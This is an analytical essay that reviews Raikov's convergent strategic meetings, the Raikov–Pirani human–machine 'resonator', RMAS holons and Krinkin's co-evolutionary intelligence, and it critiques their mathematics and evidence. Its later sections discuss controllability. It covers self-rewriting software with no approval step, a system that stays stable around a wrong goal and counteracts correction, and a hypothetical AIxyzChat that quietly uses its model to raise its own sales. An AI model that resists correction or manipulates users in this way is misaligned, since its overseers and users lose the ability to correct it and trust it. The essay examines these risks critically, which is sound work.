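P stands for logic or order, S_int for the chaos inside the problem, and S_exch for its exchange with other problems. A prime marks a rate of change. In his March 2026 slides, Raikov still uses the two S terms and their rates to describe a sustainable balance between chaotic and ordered dynamics. He calls the terms "local" and "exchange" entropy, where entropy is a measure of disorder.

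The left-hand side is half the rate of change of P² + (S_int − S_exch)², so the inequality holds when that sum is shrinking, as in the Lyapunov tests engineers use for stability. The inequality gives strange results if P measures order directly. Suppose order is 3 and rising by 1 an hour, while net chaos is 2 and falling by 1 an hour. Most people would call that a good meeting, but the left-hand side is 3 − 2 = 1, so the meeting fails the test. The formula makes better sense if P is the distance from some desired level of order. Even then, a moderator would need a way to measure the entropy of a conversation in units compatible with those of P, and Raikov's slides don't include one.

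### A convergent meeting, step by step

In practice, a moderator works with rules and software, not with open sets. Raikov describes strategic meetings of 30 to 40 people, often in a situation centre and with remote experts. Participants first arrange their goals in a three-level tree of main, external and internal goals. They then rank the goals by a method such as the analytic hierarchy process. In this process, people compare items two at a time, and software turns the comparisons into weights. If a group considers safety three times as important as parking, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

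Next the group lists the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats that could affect the goals and merges them into a short list of factors. Shortening the list matters because the participants then have to judge how strongly each factor influences the others. Seventy factors have 4,830 possible one-way links, while 15 have 210.

The factors and links make up the cognitive model, which the software stores as a matrix or as a diagram of arrows. For the shopping street, a group might decide that better buses raise the number of visitors with a strength of 0.6, and that dearer parking lowers it with a strength of 0.4. If the city raises both by 0.5, a simple linear model predicts a change in visitors of

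0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

This is the direct problem. In the inverse problem, the group asks for a rise of 0.1 and looks for actions that would produce it. Improving the buses by about 0.17 and leaving parking unchanged would also produce it, so the inverse problem has no unique answer even in this tiny model.

The software then checks the model by matching each factor and link to relevant texts in large collections of documents. An emergency team may lack the time or access for that, so Raikov proposes training a neural network on the documents beforehand. He tested this on samples of 10, 100, 1,000 and 4,868 documents, and on the largest the network identified the model's factors with 93% accuracy. The abstract of *Convergent synthesis of cognitive model based on deep learning and quantum semantics* also reports 93% accuracy, for recognising and synthesising elements of models. But *Accelerating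 human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* reports only 33% accuracy for creating cognitive models automatically, which it attributes partly to small training sets. The figures probably measure different tasks, since finding the factors is easier than working out how they fit together.

Another limitation is that a match with documents can show that people have written about buses and visitors together, but not that better buses bring visitors. Raikov's own criticism of correlation applies to this step.

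A genetic algorithm then searches the model for actions and scores each candidate plan by how well it meets the goals. The flowchart in Raikov's slides shows the usual way to select plans. If three plans have 50%, 30% and 20% of the total score, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.5 selects the first plan, a number above 0.5 and up to 0.8 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. The program repeats the draw until it has a new set of plans, then combines and mutates them, and people rejoin the process in a moderation step.

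Such a search can deal with many factors quickly, but it doesn't guarantee the best plan, and two runs may produce different plans. It also takes the group's weights as given. Raikov warns that the order and strength of the actions are critical, and that different actions on the same factors can be "successful or destructive".

Language models have been part of the procedure since 2024. Raikov, Giretti and colleagues list language-model output among the ingredients of strategic-planning experiments, alongside forecasts, expert discussion and cognitive models of 12 to 20 factors. They add that people have so far implemented the approach only "in fragments". They expect language models to raise the 33% figure greatly. They support this with an exercise in which they asked several language models about the feasibility of photonic AI and got answers about complex materials. The exercise didn't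 test whether language models can build cognitive models. A current language model could easily draft a cognitive model's factors and links from a meeting's documents, and researchers could score the draft against one made by experts.

The same paper matches the parts of the process to the topological conditions, and the 2020 paper gives the corresponding rules:

| Condition | What has to meet it | Rule for the meeting |
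|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff separation | Goals and formalised data | Put the goals in a weighted tree and keep the factors distinct |
| Compactness | Resources, including knowledge about them | Divide the resources into a finite number of groups |
| Closed graph | The language-model "operator" that turns one state of goals and resources into another | No rule for participants |

The first two rules are sensible advice, but they don't establish the mathematical conditions. Any finite list of distinct goals is Hausdorff if each goal counts as an open set, however badly the group chose the goals. Dividing a set into a few groups doesn't make it compact either. The whole numbers divide into odd and even, but they aren't compact in their usual topology. The closed graph condition requires a map, and a language model that samples its words isn't one in the required sense, because it can give two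 answers to the same question. If its developers make it deterministic and treat texts as separate points, the graph is automatically closed, but changing one word of the question can still reverse the answer.

### The reported cases

Raikov's main practical claim is that his method saves time. In the 2020 paper he writes that meetings are four to five times shorter when they follow the conditions. He also says that strategic meetings went from four days to one day, or even to four hours, which would be an eightfold reduction if a day is eight hours. He doesn't list the meetings behind either comparison. The paper is about transport emergencies, and he says that four hours is far too long for those and that the emergency version still needs to be put into practice.

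The best-known case is a tourism strategy for Moscow. The participants built a goal tree, listed about 70 factors (Raikov and Pirani say more than 65) and reduced them to 15. They weighted the links, checked the model against big data and searched it for the best scenario. The meeting took four hours.

According to Raikov's earlier account of the Moscow planning, 35 brainstorms ran simultaneously during a four-hour meeting. Raikov and Pirani write that the planning "required a baseline of 35 brainstorming sessions" and that "the new process took 4 hours", which is easy to misread as 35 sessions being replaced by one short meeting. With the usual 30 to 40 people, there would be about one brainstorm per person, so either many more people took part or a "brainstorm" was a question that participants answered in parallel. In both cases, there is no other duration to compare with the four hours.

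The second case is a method for assessing a manufacturer's strategic risk, which Raikov calls its "temperature". Managers evaluate three blocks of eight parameters each. The method uses cognitive modelling, a genetic algorithm and, to support trust, a blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter). Raikov and Pirani say the method has been tested in city building and at plants with tightly restricted access. An assessment took one to two hours, and the first proposals for improving management came in less than a week. They don't say how long the plants' previous method took, or whether the risks that managers identified were the ones that later caused trouble. The restricted access also makes it hard for outsiders to check the results.

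Neither account has a comparison group, a measure of decision quality, or a follow-up to see whether the plans worked. Both come from the method's author and his co-author, and neither cites an independent replication. The abstract of Raikov (2021), in *Applications*, states that practice has "already confirmed" the effectiveness of building cognitive semantics for AI models, but it contains no figures.

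A firm agenda, a good moderator, a deadline or an impatient senior official can also speed up agreement, so a shorter meeting doesn't by itself show that the convergence conditions work. To test them, researchers could give similar groups the same task, moderator and time limit, and have only some of them follow Raikov's rules. Experts who didn't know which group wrote which plan could then rate the results. Researchers could also drop one rule at a time. For example, letting some groups work with overlapping goals would show whether the rule tied to Hausdorff separation makes any difference.

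## How would people and machines be combined, and could the result be controlled?

In a convergent meeting, people do the reasoning and software assists them. In 2022 Raikov and Pirani proposed a closer combination, the "convergent cognitive AI resonator". The human half, which comes from Raikov, starts from a group's unclear goals and works down towards models and actions. The machine half, much of which comes from Pirani's earlier research on industrial automation, starts from small programs and builds up towards broader abilities. Raikov and Pirani expect strong AI to emerge where the two halves meet.

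### The parts of the resonator

In physics, resonance is the large vibration that builds up when something is pushed at the right frequency. Raikov and Pirani use the word as a metaphor for the insights they hope to get by making two ways of working collide. They don't propose a way to measure whether a meeting and a program are in resonance.

They don't list the resonator's components either, but their description involves human experts, cognitive models, neural networks and logic. For the shopping street, the work might divide like this:

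- Human experts set the goal, such as a livelier street that residents still regard as theirs. They also bring feelings and intentions that they can't fully state.
- The cognitive model puts the factors they agree on, such as buses and parking, into a form that a program can calculate with.
- Neural networks find patterns in documents and traffic counts and return estimates, such as next spring's visitor numbers.
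- Logic handles explicit facts and rules, such as the budget limit and the width a fire engine needs, and derives what follows from them.

Raikov and Pirani want people and machines to exchange information as queries and answers, at a level of detail that suits each participant. People give the programs goals and factors. The programs send back estimates, candidate plans, contradictions, and requests for help with anything they can't classify.

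A companion paper by Raikov and Pirani, *Contradiction of modern and social-humanitarian artificial intelligence*, describes the meeting place as a "membrane" between what people can formalise and what they can't. One mapping across the membrane turns a symbolic program into a process that unfolds over time, and the reverse mapping abstracts a program from such a process. But both the program and the process are formal, since the differential equations that describe the process are as formal as computer code. The old man's feeling about his street is neither a program nor a set of equations, so it still has to enter the system through what he says or does.

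### Holons and fixed points

The membrane consists of holons. The writer Arthur Koestler coined the word in the 1960s for a unit that is both a whole made of parts and a part of something larger. A city's bus department, for example, hears about "accessibility" from the mayor, plans in routes and timetables, and gives its depots shift rosters, so it has to work in three languages. Raikov and Pirani use the word "holarchy" for a temporary hierarchy of holons with a common purpose.

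They want a holarchy to switch levels when a program reaches the limits of its formal language. Kurt Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. A stronger system can settle some of these statements, but it has its own undecidable statements, and no program can always recognise an undecidable statement. Most practical failures, such as a broken sensor, are unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

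Each holon also needs a stable picture of its surroundings. For this, Raikov and Pirani borrow an equation from the mathematician Louis Kauffman, who developed Heinz von Foerster's work on cybernetics:

X = f(X)

X is the agent's current state, called "being", and f is "knowing", the act of querying the world and updating that state. X is a fixed point when another query doesn't change it. An unexpected answer causes "irritation" in the agent, which then has to look for a new fixed point.

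Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and an agent repeatedly moves its estimate halfway towards the thermometer reading. Then f(X) = X/2 + 10. If the agent starts at 12, its estimates go to 16, 18 and 19, approaching 20. With the rule f(X) = 2X − 20, the fixed point is still 20, but an agent that starts at 21 goes to 22, 24 and 28. So an agent may never reach a fixed point even when the equation has one. The fixed point can also be wrong. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the first agent settles on 23, and taking more readings won't correct the error.

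*Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* includes a more troubling case from the sociologist Elena Esposito, who argues that algorithms help produce the future they predict. If a shop advertises running shoes to a customer because of her profile, she may buy some, and the sale then confirms the profile. The profile becomes stable partly because the advertising changed her behaviour, and the algorithm has no data on what she would have bought otherwise.

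Raikov and Pirani cite a theorem of Church and Curry that guarantees fixed points in a setting where functions can take themselves as inputs. For any function T, if G(x) = T(x(x)), then G(G) = T(G(G)), so G(G) is a fixed point of T. The proof works even when T is "add one", although no ordinary number equals itself plus one. In that case G(G) is a computation that never finishes. An agent needs a fixed point it can reach, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

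### A program that queries black boxes

Pirani proposes building holons with a relational-model multi-agent system (RMAS). Bonci, Pirani and colleagues (2018), in *RMAS*, made the first version by connecting Matlab, a programming environment for engineers, to SQLite, a small database system. The relational model, from E. F. Codd's theory of databases, represents all data as tables, and every operation on tables produces another table. A program can therefore handle sensor readings, answers from other programs and descriptions of its own structure in the same way.

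The program queries an "oracle" for anything it can't compute itself. An oracle is a black box such as a neural network, a large database or an analogue circuit. To decide whether the city needs extra buses, the program might look up the timetable, query a neural network for the expected crowd, and compare the answer, 1,400, with the available seats. An engineer could later trace the 1,400 to that network, but couldn't tell from the record how the network arrived at it.

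Bonci, Longhi and Pirani (2021), in *IEC 61499 Device Management Model through the lenses of RMAS*, describe how a unit grows from one table, a trigger that runs when a new row arrives, and a communication channel. New rows can carry instructions for making more tables and code, and a unit can create other units. They also say that oracles make a unit a "super-Turing machine", able to do what no ordinary program can. This would require the oracle itself to have such powers, which a neural network running on an ordinary computer doesn't have.

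Bonci and colleagues argue that engineers can trust an application if they can trust every block in it, but blocks that each work exactly as specified can still conflict. For example, if a heater runs whenever a room is below 21 degrees and an air conditioner runs whenever it is above 20, they work against each other between 20 and 21 degrees.

Pirani, Bonci and Longhi published the first formal model of the architecture in 2022, in *Towards a formal model of computation for RMAS*. That year, Raikov and Pirani wrote that the main experimental obstacle was still the lack of a suitable implementation of the relational model. They also wrote that people had used parts of the resonator for 30 years, but that the human and machine halves had been separate until recently. In their companion paper, they describe a practical case, a two-day youth-policy meeting that used cognitive modelling software,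 but do not mention holons in their account of it.

### The thermostat

Raikov and Pirani explain the machine half with a thermostat:

1. The thermostat's program reads a temperature sensor and switches heaters on and off by fixed rules.
2. An unknown input arrives, perhaps because the sensor has broken, and no rule covers it.
3. The holon maps the program to a dynamical system, a description of how a state x changes over time under a control action u. They write it as ẋ = f₂₂(x,t) + B₂₂(x,t)u₂₂(t), where 22 labels the time of the problem.
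4. Quasi-sliding-mode control moves the system to a new stable condition, with new functions f₂₆ and B₂₆.
5. The holon maps the new system back to a program, which waits and requests maintenance.

They write that nobody foresaw, specified or built in this last function.

The example depends on two ideas from control engineering. A system is stable in Lyapunov's sense if, once it starts close enough to a resting point, it stays close. A ball near the bottom of a bowl is stable, and friction also brings it back to the bottom. To test for this, engineers look for a quantity V that behaves like the ball's energy: zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and falling as the system moves. If e is a room's distance from its target temperature and ė = −0.5e, they can take V = e². Then

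V̇ = 2eė = −e²

which is negative until the room reaches its target.

Sliding-mode control drives a system to a chosen line or surface and holds it there by switching rapidly. Suppose a room is 4 degrees too warm, draughts and sunshine change its temperature by at most 1 degree an hour, and the equipment can change it by 3. Even when draughts and sunshine work against the equipment, the error shrinks by at least 2 degrees an hour, so the room reaches its target within two hours. With several variables, the designer chooses a surface that leads towards the goal, and the system slides along it. A digital controller can switch only at intervals, so it keeps the system in a narrow band around the surface, which is called quasi-sliding mode.

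Raikov and Pirani name these tools but don't carry out the repair. They never write down f₂₂ or f₂₆ for the thermostat. For the mapping, they rely on a general construction by Mesarovic and Takahara in which the expressions of a formal language become states and its theorems become equilibrium points. The construction uses Gödel's method of coding expressions as whole numbers, and neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated expressions. Sliding-mode control requires a direction in which to push, and these codes provide no useful way to determine it.

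The control step has its own problem, because sliding-mode control only moves a system towards a surface that a designer has already chosen. It also needs an accurate measurement of the error. If a broken temperature sensor always reads 15 degrees when the target is 20, the controller keeps heating even after the temperature passes 20.

Even if the control worked, stability wouldn't guarantee a request for maintenance, because a thermostat that switches off for ever is also stable. The mapping back to a program is "forgetful", meaning that it discards structure, so it can't add the meaning "call an engineer", which someone has to supply. In the companion paper, Raikov and Pirani concede that their equation "still fails to address completely" the reorganisation that irritation requires.

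An engineer would normally write a rule in advance to turn off the heater and show a fault code if the reading is missing or absurd. A current AI coding system could read the error log and write such a rule for a fault nobody had listed. This is close to what Raikov and Pirani wanted, but without a proof of stability.

### Trust and control

Raikov and Pirani want strong AI to emerge in a way that people can explain, and write that this emergence should be kept "under control", but they don't provide a tested way to do this. A year earlier, Bonci and colleagues, including Pirani, wrote that relying on emergence "unavoidably hinders explainability and controllability". RMAS helps by recording what passes between the black boxes. But Pirani also intends it as a testbed for software that improves itself, and he and Raikov note that such software could replace its original algorithm completely.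 People would then have to check the new rules after each rewrite, and the paper has no procedure for approving a rewrite.

Raikov and Pirani think the main ethical danger from AI is misplaced human trust, not an uncontrollable superintelligence or "killer drones". They expect people to accept faulty results, misunderstand them and gradually lose their own analytical skills. For example, a mayor who sees the figure of 1,400 passengers may stop asking the bus drivers. Raikov and Pirani also worry about companies that compromise their ethics under market pressure. Fear for their reputation restrains these companies, but AI tools for manipulating public opinion weaken that restraint. Raikov and Pirani hope that citizens who organise themselves through "network democracy" can restore it.

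Over-trust is a real danger, but they give no argument that runaway systems are a smaller one. Beside that remark they cite *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues. The two dangers also reinforce each other, because people who trust a system too much are slower to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Explanations don't always help, and the 2024 paper on explaining language models mentions a worry that visual ones can make people overconfident. That worry could apply to the paper's own causal diagrams.

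### Stable around the wrong goal

A stable system can still be dangerous. For example, a thermostat set to 35 degrees in a baby's room may pass every Lyapunov test of stability. If a parent opens the window, a sliding-mode controller counteracts the cold air as a disturbance. Unless the designers let the parent change the target, better control makes the system harder to correct. The imaginary AIxyzChat has a similar problem, since it could explain its causal model clearly while using that model to increase its own sales.

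Raikov's best reply is that people are part of the system that has to become stable. In the companion paper, Raikov and Pirani extend the fixed-point equation to

⟨S, E, X⟩ = T(⟨S, E, X⟩)

where S is society, E the observer and X the thing observed. If the parent objects, E is still changing and the whole system hasn't reached a fixed point. In a convergent meeting, people also choose the goals before any program searches for a plan. This is a better answer than stability of the machine alone would give. However, the equation also holds if the parent gives up, or if the machine persuades her that 35 degrees is fine. It needs a further condition on how people come to agree.

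People inside the system may also be unable to check it. If a model solves a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, they can inspect only the answer. Checking an answer can still be easier than finding it. For example, someone who could never factor a large number can multiply the proposed factors with a calculator. For harder cases, *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* suggests that experts could rely on a "cascade" of other language models, some of which may be better at understanding how a model reasons. This could catch many errors, but models with similar training may miss the same ones, and someone still has to decide which checker to believe. A plan for a city also has no simple test like multiplication. Raikov's experts can say whether they want the promised result, but they may not be able to tell whether the plan will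 produce it.

### Krinkin's co-evolution

In *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence*, Krinkin, Shichkina and Ignatyev (2021) also reject data-centred AI and want people to be part of the system. They argue that nobody can collect enough data to model very complex systems, that training takes too much computing power and energy, and that the results can't be explained. They also thought data-centred development was approaching its limits, but that is hard to maintain given the progress of language models since then.

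They propose instead that people and machines teach each other. In their medical example, a device measures involuntary limb movements and an AI system picks out characteristic patterns. Specialists link these patterns to stages of disease, label the data and retrain the system, which then looks for further patterns. The specialists also learn some neurology. The paper reports no accuracy figures or patient outcomes, but researchers could test this proposal more easily than resonance, by measuring whether both the specialists and the system improve from one round to the next.

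For Raikov, people supply meaning that no machine can fully formalise. In Krinkin and colleagues' co-evolutionary system, however, either a person or a program can perform a given cognitive function, so machines might gradually take over more of the work. Krinkin and colleagues still consider people necessary, because someone has to define the problem, want it solved and recognise a solution. This is a good reason for people to keep the right to judge the result, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't find the solution alone.

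Krinkin and colleagues are also more worried about losing control. They warn that if people hand over the calculations they can't do, they may gradually lose control of strategic goals and of the "taboos" that limit a machine's actions. They compare this to a captain and a helmsman changing places, and think that even giving machines an equal say in final decisions could be risky for people. Raikov and Pirani don't say who should make the final decisions.

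Krinkin and colleagues want people to keep understanding the machine part as both develop. This addresses the problem of checking more directly than the resonator does, but it requires people to keep up with AI models that developers replace every few months, when training a neurologist takes more than a decade.
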